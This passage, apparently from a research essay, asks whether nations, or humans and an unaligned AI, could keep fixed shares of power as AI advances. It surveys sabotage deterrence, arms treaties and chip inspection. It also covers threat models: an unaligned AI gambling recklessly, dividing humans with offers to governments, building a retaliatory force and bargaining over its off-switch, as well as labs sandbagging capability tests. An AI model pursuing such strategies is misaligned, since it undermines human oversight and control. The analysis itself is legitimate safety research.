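Neither treaty gives any country a share of the resources, but they treat the use of those resources very differently. In Antarctica, the ban on mining means that nobody's holdings grow at anyone else's expense. Countries also gave up little by accepting it, since mining under a thick ice sheet was not profitable. The Outer Space Treaty calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and leaves every country free to use it. A country cannot own the Moon, but the treaty does not clearly stop it from keeping what it digs up there. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own resources they extract from asteroids. *3 stages of competition* argues that even seizing power by building a Dyson swarm would currently be legal.

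Using a place can also keep others out of it. The Artemis Accords, US-led principles for exploring space, provide for "safety zones" around a country's operations. Georgia Tech explains that the accords do not specify how to define these zones, and critics worry that countries could use them to make territorial claims in practice. An early test is most likely at the Moon's south pole, which probably has water ice. The Belfer Center expects that reaching such places first could give a country influence over who can use them later.

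The law of the sea comes closer to allocating shares. Under its rules for the deep seabed, a company that applies to mine may have to identify two sites of similar value, and an international authority reserves one of them for itself or for developing countries. Such a rule protects shares only if the country most able to ignore it agrees to follow it. The United States never joined this system, and in 2025 it moved to license seabed mining under its own law.

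So far, access to space has not been proportional to economic size. The United States has about a quarter of world output, but a single American company, SpaceX, launches nearly 80% of all payload sent into space, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026). Much of this payload is SpaceX's own communications satellites, which take up orbits and radio frequencies but do not yet capture much of the Sun's energy. In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought's Davidson and his former colleague Avi Parrack discussed how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in regular use. The early leader would have more chances to improve its designs, and it would no longer have to launch everything from Earth once it could build from material already in space.

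They also discussed whether the United States could use this lead to shut its rivals out of space, and whether weapons in orbit could undermine nuclear deterrence by shooting down missiles. Parrack expects the United States to build such a capability but not use it. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or attacks on launch sites. Davidson's 2025 analysis excludes this kind of military intervention, so it describes how far one country could pull ahead if nobody used force to stop it.

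## Whether growth itself can be limited by threats or treaties

A country that saw a rival pulling far ahead in AI might threaten to use force to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would do this and proposes turning the threat into a stable regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them. This would extend deterrence to a rival's activities inside its own borders, which deterrence doesn't usually cover.

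### What triggers sabotage

Under MAIM, rivals respond with sabotage when a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The main warning sign is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A rival could begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centers as a last resort.

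Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this position, with or without a treaty. A country that alone controlled superintelligence might find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and if it lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger too. Either way, they have reason to act. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that rivals also have the means to act. Advanced AI depends on enormous data centers that are hard to bury, most labs have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

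Critics including Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates a prediction from a recommendation. The prediction is that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because it will back down rather than risk a world war. The recommendation is that the United States and China should advance slowly together under the continuing threat of sabotage.

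Some evidence weighs against the prediction. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr writes that neither government seems to see the contest this way so far. American officials assume they can stay ahead. Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

### What MAIM leaves free to grow

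MAIM is meant to stop one state from dominating the others, but their shares of resources could still change a lot. Suppose two countries have equally good AI, but one has 80% of their combined chips and robots. If its stock grows at 50% a year and its rival's at 30%, it will have 94% after ten years. It has not started a recursion or gained an ability its rival lacks, so MAIM gives its rival no clear reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues encourage this kind of growth, since competitiveness is another part of their strategy.

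MAIM might still prevent the fastest changes, such as those Davidson thought a six-month lead could bring during a rapid burst of AI progress. If fear of sabotage kept both countries from starting such a burst, neither would gain that advantage, but each would keep growing as fast as its factories and existing AI allowed.

The protection would probably be temporary too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect deterrence to slow AI progress rather than stop it. Algorithms and chips would keep improving until developers no longer needed the huge data centers that make good targets. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only to delay destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a regime that is easier to verify.

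### Observation and red lines

A state can sabotage a rival's bid for dominance only if it learns of the bid in time. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress might also happen too quickly for spies to report it, or be spread across many sites. Spying also creates a problem, because a country that can watch a rival's research closely can steal it.

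A country might miss a real bid, or mistakenly attack a rival that is stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service. Suppose one in 50 of the large projects it watches is a real bid, and its intelligence agencies recognize 90% of real bids but also raise the alarm about 5% of ordinary projects. Only about 27% of their alarms would be correct.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to reduce the danger through inspections and regular talks, and think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept these. This is a fair argument for preferring MAIM to an unrestrained race, but it helps less with keeping shares fixed, which would require states to detect ordinary differences in growth as well as one dramatic project.

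The red line is also uncertain. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections estimate that it would take months to years, and that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

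But an attack that blacks out a country is easy to recognize, even if nobody has defined the threshold. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. If he is right, the sudden grab for power that MAIM is supposed to deter may never happen, but a country could still fall steadily behind.

### Self-defense or coercion

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this mistakes self-defense for aggression. They argue that the state seeking total dominance is acting coercively, and that a rival threatening sabotage is trying to preserve some balance of power.

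In Schelling's terms, a coercive threat can still be defensive. A threat to keep a country from starting a recursion is deterrence, while a threat to make it close its data centers or slow its growth is compellence. The more states extended MAIM beyond bids for dominance to limit ordinary growth, the more they would rely on compellence, which is harder than deterrence.

The threat must also be believable. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the easier task of disrupting a leading project. Even if a threat to do that is believable, a state that wanted to hold its rival's share constant would have to restrain a whole industry for decades.

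### When the prize is too large

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that sabotage would be punishment enough, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. Suppose a project costs 5 units, has a 10% chance of succeeding despite sabotage, and would bring 100 units if it did. On average, trying is worth 5 units more than giving up. To deter the state from trying, rivals would have to impose a further penalty of at least 5.6 units whenever the project failed.

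Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state goes ahead with its project, because the state would have to spend money protecting it and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They don't think a state would continue regardless of the consequences.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how a large prize can defeat deterrence when the feared disaster would strike everyone. Two states race to deploy advanced AI. The leader pays a cost *I*. With probability *π*, the AI is safe and worth *V*, and the follower receives a fraction *S* of this. Otherwise, there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

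Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. If *S* is below one-half, leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), no matter how large *D* is.

For example, let *I* be 10, *π* one-half, *S* zero, *V* 200 and *D* 1,000. The leader expects −410 and the follower −500, so each state prefers to lead even though it expects a loss either way. If *D* is 10,000, the payoffs are −4,910 and −5,000, and leading is still better by 90.

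Both states would prefer that nobody deployed the AI, which would give each a payoff of zero. Tan assumes that the race is already under way, so a state that waits expects its rival to deploy. In an earlier model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, which Tan discusses and which begins before the race, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of being first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) likewise looks for the levels of harm at which a moratorium on superintelligence would serve states' own interests.

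Tan does not model sabotage, which would hurt only the leader and so would not cancel out. But the model includes a similar penalty that applies only to the leader, and only if its AI is unsafe. In the example, a penalty of 100 raises the prize needed to make leading worthwhile from 20 to 120. The prize is 200, so each state still wants to lead. A large enough penalty would deter them, but if the penalty is fixed, a bigger prize could make leading worthwhile again.

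Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If each state receives half no matter which one deploys first, neither gains by leading. The same is true of unequal shares. If one side would always receive 99% of the prize and the other 1%, neither would gain by going first, and each would save the cost *I* by waiting. A believable promise to preserve existing shares would therefore remove this reason to race.

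The winner would have to keep that promise after gaining the power to break it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the power shift problem. A government might post a bond of $1 trillion, about 3% of current American output, which it would lose if it broke the promise. If output then grew a hundredfold, the bond would equal only 0.03% of output. Governments also change, and a leader who intends to keep the promise today may be out of office when the time comes to keep it.

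Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure that AI will bring dominance at all, because modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. But the restraint they discuss is a promise not to threaten other countries' survival, and a country could keep that promise while its share of the world's resources grew enormously.

### Battleships and cruisers

Rivals can also try to fix a ratio by treaty. In Washington in February 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to hold the tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to a ratio of 5:5:3. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each. The five powers also agreed to scrap many ships and to build almost no new capital ships for ten years.

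Japan had wanted 70% of the American total. The Americans held out for 60% because their codebreakers had read in Japanese telegrams that Tokyo would accept it. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. The ratio was also better for Japan than it looked, because the American economy was several times larger and the United States could have outbuilt Japan by far more than five to three in an unlimited race.

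The treaty limited total tonnage only for capital ships and aircraft carriers. A cruiser could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, but there was no limit on how many a navy could have. All three navies were soon building cruisers at or near this size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruiser fleets, partly because Britain and the United States could not agree on what to count. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers, many of them small, to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer and larger ones.

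The London Naval Treaty of 1930 finally covered the other main classes, but with different ratios.

| Class of ship | American limit (tons) | Japanese limit (tons) | Japan's limit relative to America's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
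| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Across the four classes added in 1930, Japan's limit was almost exactly the 70% it had failed to get for battleships.

Navies could evade even these wider limits. Japan gave its four *Mogami*-class cruisers 6-inch guns, so they counted as light cruisers, but designed them to take 8-inch guns, which it installed in 1939, after the treaties had lapsed. Navies had to report the size of new ships but did not have to allow inspections, and the *Mogami* class was much heavier than Japan reported.

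Navies also did not have to build up to their limits. Japan built close to its limits while the United States fell well short of its own, so the real ratio in the early 1930s was more favorable to Japan than the agreed one. Congress did not authorize a fleet of full treaty strength until 1934.

In December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. It demanded naval equality with Britain and the United States, and walked out of the talks in January 1936 when they refused. The treaty's ratio expired at the end of that year. In 1937, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit of 35,000. In 1940, Congress authorized a 70% expansion of the American fleet, which Japan could not match. The treaty had limited warships but not shipyards or steel production, which mattered most once it ended.

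### Launchers and warheads

The 1972 missile agreement, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), had a similar gap. It limited the United States to 1,710 launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines, and the Soviet Union to 2,358. It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the Americans were ahead in both.

A missile with multiple warheads can strike several targets from one launcher. During the 1970s, the United States put Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into 550 silos. It also put Poseidon missiles, with about ten warheads each, into 31 submarines with 16 launch tubes each. Together, these 1,046 launchers could deliver about 6,600 warheads. The Soviet Union soon deployed multiple warheads too, often on larger missiles. Each side's destructive power could therefore change greatly while its number of launchers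 stayed within the agreed limits.

Negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines but not the inside of a missile. The START treaty of 1991, almost twenty years after SALT I, let inspectors check how many warheads a missile carried. An agreement can thus limit what is easy to count and encourage each side to improve features that are harder to count.

### Guarantees of sovereignty and of the balance of power

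Similar questions arise in proposals to control AI through its chips. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is a security device attached to an AI chip. It could prove to outsiders how someone had used the chip, or prevent forbidden uses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes two promises that states might make with such devices.

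A sovereignty guarantee assures other states that a country's AI will not threaten their independence, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A balance-of-power guarantee assures them that no major state will get too far ahead. Only the second comes close to fixing shares of resources, because a country can honor a sovereignty guarantee while its rivals' shares shrink toward zero.

Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer sovereignty guarantees, which would let them keep most of the benefits of progress. States that are behind have reason to demand a balance of power early, while they still have economic and military leverage. If they settle for a promise about known weapons, they may be hopelessly weak by the time someone invents a new weapon.

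Aarne and Petrie discuss several ways to preserve a balance, and each of them leaves some route to an advantage.

| Method | How one side could still gain |
|---|---|
| Limit the computation used to train a model | Better algorithms, or more computing power for running AI researchers |
| Limit scores on tests of ability | Hidden abilities, or more copies of an equally good model |
| Require states to share their best models | More chips on which to run them |
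| Let each side veto the other's new AI projects | Concessions in return for withholding the veto |

The veto works somewhat like MAIM, since a country that is behind could refuse to let the leader continue unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology. Aarne and Petrie see this bargaining power as an advantage of the method, but it could also let a country demand more than its existing share.

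Limits on training also weaken as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of 243 times as much computation after five years. The same limit could also leave one country ahead of another. If two countries started with equally efficient algorithms, and one's became three times as efficient each year while the other's became four times as efficient, the second country's algorithms would be more than four times as efficient as the first's after five years.

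Barnett therefore describes a regime that would also restrict some AI research. States would move large clusters of chips into monitored data centers, track the production of new chips, and let other countries check that they were complying. Inspectors might also interview researchers. Chip production is fairly easy to track today because the industry is concentrated, but a state could refuse to let inspectors into military sites. Barnett wants to stop the training of dangerous models, but the regime would still allow countries to run existing ones, so a country with more chips could keep using them to grow faster.

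Inspection can be effective without checking every chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining a random sample of one in every 1,000 finished chips. If a manufacturer had tampered with 100 chips, the chance of finding at least one would be only about 10%. With 1,000 it would be 63%, and with 5,000 over 99%. Sampling would thus be good at catching large-scale cheating, which is the kind most likely to affect shares, but it would not find chips that a state had made in a secret factory.

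### Perplexity as a yardstick

An agreement to limit the capability of AI models would need a way to measure it. One candidate is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of one-half in one place and one-eighth in another. The geometric mean of these probabilities is one-quarter, so its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is attractive because it gives a single number for any model that assigns probabilities to text.

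But a model's capability depends on more than how well it predicts text. A lab could, for example, use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well, to make the model more capable without making it better at predicting text. Navies did something similar under the Washington treaty when they built cruisers instead of battleships.

A limit on ability also gives a lab a reason to make its model look worse than it is. Suppose a lab adds a final step that takes half of the probability in each prediction and spreads it evenly over every word in the vocabulary. The correct word's probability usually falls by about half, so perplexity roughly doubles. But the model still ranks the words in the same order, and the lab can remove the step whenever it likes. Inspectors with full access to the model could catch this, but the limit would then depend on their access as much as on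 the perplexity figure.

Even if every country obeyed the same perplexity limit, the one with the most chips could still run the most copies.

### What it would take to fix shares

An agreement to fix shares would first need a way to measure them. Total output is the obvious choice, but China's share of it is larger at purchasing power parity than at market exchange rates. A country that had to slow its growth whenever its share rose would prefer whichever measure made its share look smaller.

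The agreement might not have to limit growth. In the earlier example, where 99 units grow at 5% a year and 1 unit grows at 15%, the small side could hand over about 9% of its holdings to the large side at the end of each year. The division would then stay at 99 to 1, and both sides would keep getting richer. A missed payment would also give a deterrent threat a definite act on a known date to respond to, which growth alone does not provide.

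But the first payment would be worth only about a tenth of a unit, and nobody would believe a threat of mutual ruin over that. The agreement would need a smaller penalty that the other side would be willing to impose, such as a loss of trade. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for enforcing AI agreements and mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how well inspectors can detect it. Suppose a country gains 10 units by cheating if nobody notices. With a 50% chance of detection, a penalty of just over 10 units is enough to deter it. With a 10% chance, the penalty must be more than 90 units. Poor verification therefore requires larger threats, which are harder to believe.

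The agreement would also have to cover the substitutes for whatever it limited. A limit on training computation would have to account for better algorithms, the number of copies in use, and robots. The agreement would also have to cover resources in space, since these could eventually far exceed those on Earth. Broader coverage means more intrusive inspection. Aarne and Petrie think that verifying even the narrower promise not to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents would, in the long run, require monitoring a country's entire research system.

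## Whether humans could keep their share against an unaligned AI

In Christiano's example, humans share the world with an unaligned AI that has 1% of its resources. Even if mutual deterrence keeps the two from attacking each other, humans will end up with about 99% of the influence only if four further conditions hold. Their resources must grow about as fast as the AI's. They must save about as large a fraction of their resources as the AI does. Making threats must not gain either side a larger share. And the two must divide whatever nobody owns yet, such as space, in proportion to what they already have.

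Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI alignment, commented on Christiano's post that "assumption" was a confusing word for this, because Christiano seemed to be proposing that people work to make it true. Christiano replied that he had meant something one could assume for the sake of argument, but he agreed that the goal of making it true needed a better name.

### Fragility, recklessness and coordination

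Christiano lists several ways humans might be at a disadvantage, including their fragility. An AI could keep running after an engineered pandemic that killed every person, and humans could not retaliate the same way because pathogens don't harm computers. People who want to shape the distant future have to survive, or at least leave behind an AI that knows what they would have wanted.

How much this matters depends on whether protection takes resources once or continually. Building a shelter reduces people's holdings only once. But suppose both sides could grow at 15% a year, and the humans have to divert a fifth of their growth to air filters, guards and vaccines. They then grow at 12%, and the AI catches up with them in about 150 years.

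An unaligned AI could also increase its share by being more reckless than humans. For example, a technology might double the holdings of whoever uses it, with a 10% risk each time of destroying everyone. If the AI uses it ten times and nobody else does, the world has a 35% chance of surviving, in which case the AI owns 91% of it. The AI's expected share rises from 1% to 32%. The humans can't safely do the same. If each of the 99 human groups and the AI used the technology just once, the chance of survival would be about 1 in 38,000. Each user keeps the gains from its own gamble but shares the risk with everyone. Taylor's theorem rules this out by assuming a fixed prize.

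Christiano also considers whether AIs might coordinate with each other more easily than people do. The theorem partly allows for this, since its proof treats everyone outside the majority as a single coalition. Taylor notes in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. That advantage doesn't undermine the proof, because the majority's teams act independently and each only has to coordinate as well as the minority does.

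People could still find it difficult to coordinate. If the AI held 1% of resources and eight billion people owned equal shares of the rest, it would take about 80 million people to match the AI's share, while the AI might be many copies of one program. Aligned AI could help by negotiating on people's behalf, but they would still have to agree on what to ask it for.

The AI could also try to divide the humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) repeats Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI might send its source code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. If one government accepted, the humans would no longer be a 99% majority with a common interest in stopping the AI.

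People may also have trouble recognizing a good strategy. Dai worried that an AI that respects its users' short-term preferences will also defer to their mistakes, including their failure to understand an unaligned AI's subtle plan. Christiano answered that he had in mind a broad preference, something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want," rather than a narrow instruction to start a car company. The AI would work out how to do it. This helps if people can trust an AI with such a broad instruction, which depends on having solved much of the alignment problem.

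### Spending on the present

People also care about things other than influence over the distant future, such as living comfortably now, and an unaligned AI may not want anything comparable. Suppose the humans invest a tenth of their 99 units in the future and spend the rest on themselves, while the AI invests its whole unit. The humans then have 9.9 units invested and the AI has 1. If both investments grow at the same rate, the AI ends with 1/10.9, or about 9%, of the influence over the distant future.

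Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic logic of strategy-stealing. A lasting difference in growth rates is more dangerous because it compounds. The table compares the AI's share after one round of human spending with its share if the humans spend nothing at first but grow more slowly every year.

| Years | One round of spending, then equal growth | AI grows 1 point faster | AI grows 9 points faster |
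|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 25 | 9% | 1.3% | 9% |
| 50 | 9% | 1.6% | 48% |
| 100 | 9% | 2.7% | 99% |
| 500 | 9% | 60% | nearly 100% |

A gap of one percentage point takes 230 years to do as much damage as the single round of spending, but the damage keeps growing after that.

The last column shows what could happen if humans kept spending on the present. Suppose resources earn 10% a year, the AI reinvests everything it earns, and the humans reinvest a tenth of what they earn. The AI's resources then grow at 10% a year and the humans' at 1%. The AI overtakes the humans after about 51 years, even though they never touch their original 99 units and so seem more prudent than the humans who spent nine-tenths of their resources at the start. Christiano's example is therefore reassuring only if people eventually stop spending a larger fraction of their income than the AI does.

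This might happen in practice. Nobody can enjoy a billion times today's consumption the way they enjoy the first doubling, so people may reinvest more as they become richer. Timing also matters. If countries and AIs claim space in proportion to what they invest in reaching it, and humans are still spending nine-tenths of their resources at home at that point, the AI gets about 9% of space, and humans can't recover that share by saving more later.

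Dai objected that even a one-time advantage could cost much of the future's potential value, especially if people would, after reflection, wish they had given the long term more weight. Christiano shared the concern that people may not understand or care about the long-term future. He was particularly worried that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Handing resources over is worse than consuming them because it increases the AI's share more. Suppose humans have 99 units and the AI has 1. If the humans consume 89.1 units and invest 9.9, the AI has 9% of what remains. If they give the AI the 89.1 units, it has 90.1 units out of 100.

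### Taxing or stopping the minority

A majority has options that a minority lacks. Christiano suggests that it could tax savers to undo the AI's advantage. In the spending example, the humans would have to take about 89% of the AI's investment and add it to their own to restore the 99-to-1 division.

The humans would have to design the tax so that it lowered the AI's share. If they took half of everyone's savings, including their own, and spent the proceeds on consumption, they would have 4.95 units invested and the AI would have 0.5, so the AI's share would still be 9%. If they invested the proceeds on behalf of humanity, the AI's share would fall to just under 5%.

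A majority can also stop a minority without copying its strategy. If an AI with 1% of resources is planning to release a pathogen, people can seize its computers rather than build a pathogen of their own. The power to shut down a much weaker opponent could make up for many of the disadvantages on Christiano's list. It would stop the reckless AI in the earlier example before its second gamble, provided people noticed the first.

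Mutual deterrence takes away much of humans' power to stop an unaligned AI's growth, because seizing its computers is an attack and the AI could retaliate. Suppose humans expect the AI to gain half of all influence if they leave it alone. They should stop it now if retaliation would destroy a tenth of everything, since they would keep about 90%. But if retaliation would destroy 60%, they would keep only about 40% and would do better to let it grow.

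A majority that wants to keep its share would therefore prefer one-way deterrence, in which it can punish the AI but the AI cannot retaliate. This gives the AI a reason to build a retaliatory force before its growth alarms anyone, and gives humans a reason to act before that force is ready. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which humans fear that an AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects humans to try to shut it down, and each has a reason to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate.

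People would still have some ways to restrain the AI. They could refuse to sell it chips, electricity or factory equipment, and a threat to ruin the world over a lost contract would be hard to believe. If the AI's money were in their banks, they could also collect a tax by keeping part of it, without compelling the AI to do anything. The AI would then need a compellent threat to get the money back. These methods work best while the AI depends on human suppliers. They also require people to act together, as in a single trading bloc, because one willing supplier could make the refusal useless.

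### A contest among 100 equals

Christiano's division of the humans into 99 groups assumes that the groups can stay about as strong as the AI and as each other. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) gives a reason to doubt this. It tries to explain the "iron law of oligarchy," the claim by the early twentieth-century sociologist Robert Michels that power in large organizations always ends up with a few people.

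In Papazyan's model, *N* family lines compete over many periods. Each player lives for one period, inherits a stock of power that decays over time, and decides how much to add to it. The players then compete for that period's resources, and a player with power *x* wins with probability proportional to *e*^(λ*x*), where λ measures how strongly differences in power affect the outcome. Adding power quickly takes disproportionately more effort than adding it slowly, and no one can exceed a fixed maximum.

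If a player's chance of winning is *p*, a little extra power raises it at the rate λ*p*(1 − *p*). The rate is highest in an even contest between two players, where it equals 0.25λ. With 100 equal players, each has a 1% chance and the rate is only 0.0099λ, about 25 times lower. Each player faces so much combined competition that a little extra power hardly changes its chance of winning.

An equal division in which everyone has the maximum power lasts only if this rate is higher than the marginal cost of maintaining that power. With λ = 4 and a marginal cost of 0.1, equality can last among 38 players but not among 39. For equality to last among 100 players, the marginal cost would have to be below about 0.04. When equality is unstable, those who fall behind have less and less reason to compete, and a leader or a small group pulls ahead. Papazyan shows that if the maximum is high enough, rule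 by one player or by a few can last in a group of any size, unless the marginal cost is so high that nobody would maintain power.

This is bad for most of the 99 human groups, but less clearly bad for humanity's total share. The players in the model are interchangeable, so if they begin as equals and small accidents decide who gets ahead, each has the same chance of becoming the dictator. The AI has a 1% chance, and there is a 99% chance that the dictator is one of the human groups. The expected human share is still 99%, but humans now get either everything or nothing, and even if one human group wins, the other 98 lose. Someone who wants a future shaped by many people's values should find this much worse than a secure 99%.

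The lottery is fair only if no one starts with an advantage. In Papazyan's model, a small early lead can decide the outcome, so an AI that is slightly better at gathering power, or that starts earlier, may have far more than a 1% chance.

The main result depends heavily on the players' short lives. Papazyan notes that if players are very patient instead, equality at maximum power becomes the only stable outcome, because they make sacrifices for a limited time to reach the maximum and enjoy the benefits forever. An AI that wants to influence the distant future would be patient, and so would aligned AI working for people with the same aim, so this exception may fit Christiano's example better than the main result does. The worrying case is a patient AI competing with 99 impatient human groups. Papazyan doesn't analyze this mixture, but the incentives are similar to those in the spending example,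 since the AI would keep building up power after the human groups had stopped finding it worthwhile.

The model also leaves out much of what this contest would involve. Players consume the resources they win and cannot use them to buy more power, so there is no economic growth. They also can't destroy the prize, retaliate against a rival, or merge. If the 99 groups could act as a single player that began far ahead of the AI, the same discouragement that breaks up a contest of 100 equals would make the AI give up.

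### Bargains that are hard to keep

If neither side can safely stop the other, they will have to make agreements. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the standard bargaining model of war to examine whether agreements between humans and AI would last. He considers AIs that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity.

As in Powell's bargaining model, some peaceful division should be better for both sides than war, but only if they roughly agree on the odds of winning. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of everything, each expects to get 56% of the original total by fighting, and no division can give both sides that much.

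Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely here. Benchmark scores are of little use for predicting who would win a war, there are no past wars between humans and AI to learn from, and the two sides may analyze the same information differently. Many people may also assume that AI will always obey, put their own chance of victory at 100%, and so see no reason to bargain.

Even a good agreement may not last if one side is growing stronger. In Fearon's model, a declining state may keep the peace through a long series of small concessions when power shifts gradually. Goldstein points out that AI might instead improve in sudden jumps, or improve itself at an accelerating rate. Humans would then have to trust an AI to respect terms that it could soon overturn.

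Negotiations would probably cover whether AIs may improve themselves and whether humans keep an off-switch. Both subjects make this worse, because they are themselves sources of power. A compromise that allows a little self-improvement makes the AI a little stronger, so it can ask for more next time. An AI that accepts an off-switch gives up most of its bargaining power, including any power to insist on the rest of the agreement.

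Goldstein therefore recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting AI systems' ability to improve other AI systems. This would help keep shares fixed as well as prevent war, since it would remove one source of unequal growth. But a cap, like a limit on perplexity, would leave the AI free to run more copies. The cap also has to come early, because once an AI can retaliate, humans cannot simply impose a limit on it. They would have to negotiate over self-improvement, which Goldstein considers one of the hardest bargains to make.

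Some of his other proposals would make peace more likely by giving AIs more to lose. Humans could grant them property and contract rights so that both sides benefit from trade. They could even give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that any fighting might focus on its borders. Giving up some resources for peace could be sensible, but it would reduce the humans' 99% share.

Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to keep limited once it began. People often spare an enemy's cities in the hope that the enemy will spare theirs, but AIs may have no civilians or cities, and their data centers may be inside human ones. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, holding back makes sense only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do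 the same. Human enemies can draw that confidence from precedent and shared customs, which humans and AIs would lack.

### Commitments before the bargaining starts

If humans delegate to aligned AI, much of the bargaining may be between AIs that can make promises and threats that people cannot. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni's June 2026 post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two agents that prepare before they negotiate. Each can bind itself to a rule for how it will bargain, choose whether to learn what the other has committed to, or wait while it thinks and develops better ways to commit. Once each knows the other's rule, they state their demands and what they will do if these conflict. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource. Otherwise, each does what it said it would, which may mean war.

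The rules can be conditional. One of DiGiovanni's examples is an agent that demands everything if it can prove that the other will eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. An agent might also refuse to learn about its rival's commitments, to show that committing early won't influence it. This is risky because the rival can do the same.

DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium. They may guess wrong about each other and lock in demands that cannot both be met. If an AI representing humanity commits to taking at least 95% of some newly reachable asteroids, and the unaligned AI commits to taking at least 10%, the demands add up to 105% and neither AI can back down.

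The model doesn't tie the outcome to what each side already owns, so it gives no reason to expect a 99-to-1 division of unclaimed resources. DiGiovanni mentions that developers could give AIs strong norms of impartiality or symmetry in bargaining, which might prevent some conflicts. But two impartial bargainers could easily decide that the fair division is half each. They would arrive at 99 to 1 only if they gave equal weight to each unit of existing resources rather than to each bargainer.

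The model is deliberately simple. It includes only two agents, so neither has a reputation to protect with anyone else, and it assumes that all commitments are fully believable and that neither agent has private information. It shows that better ways of making commitments do not guarantee peace, because each side can use them to make demands as well as promises. It does not predict how often bargaining would fail.

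### An AI that threats may not deter

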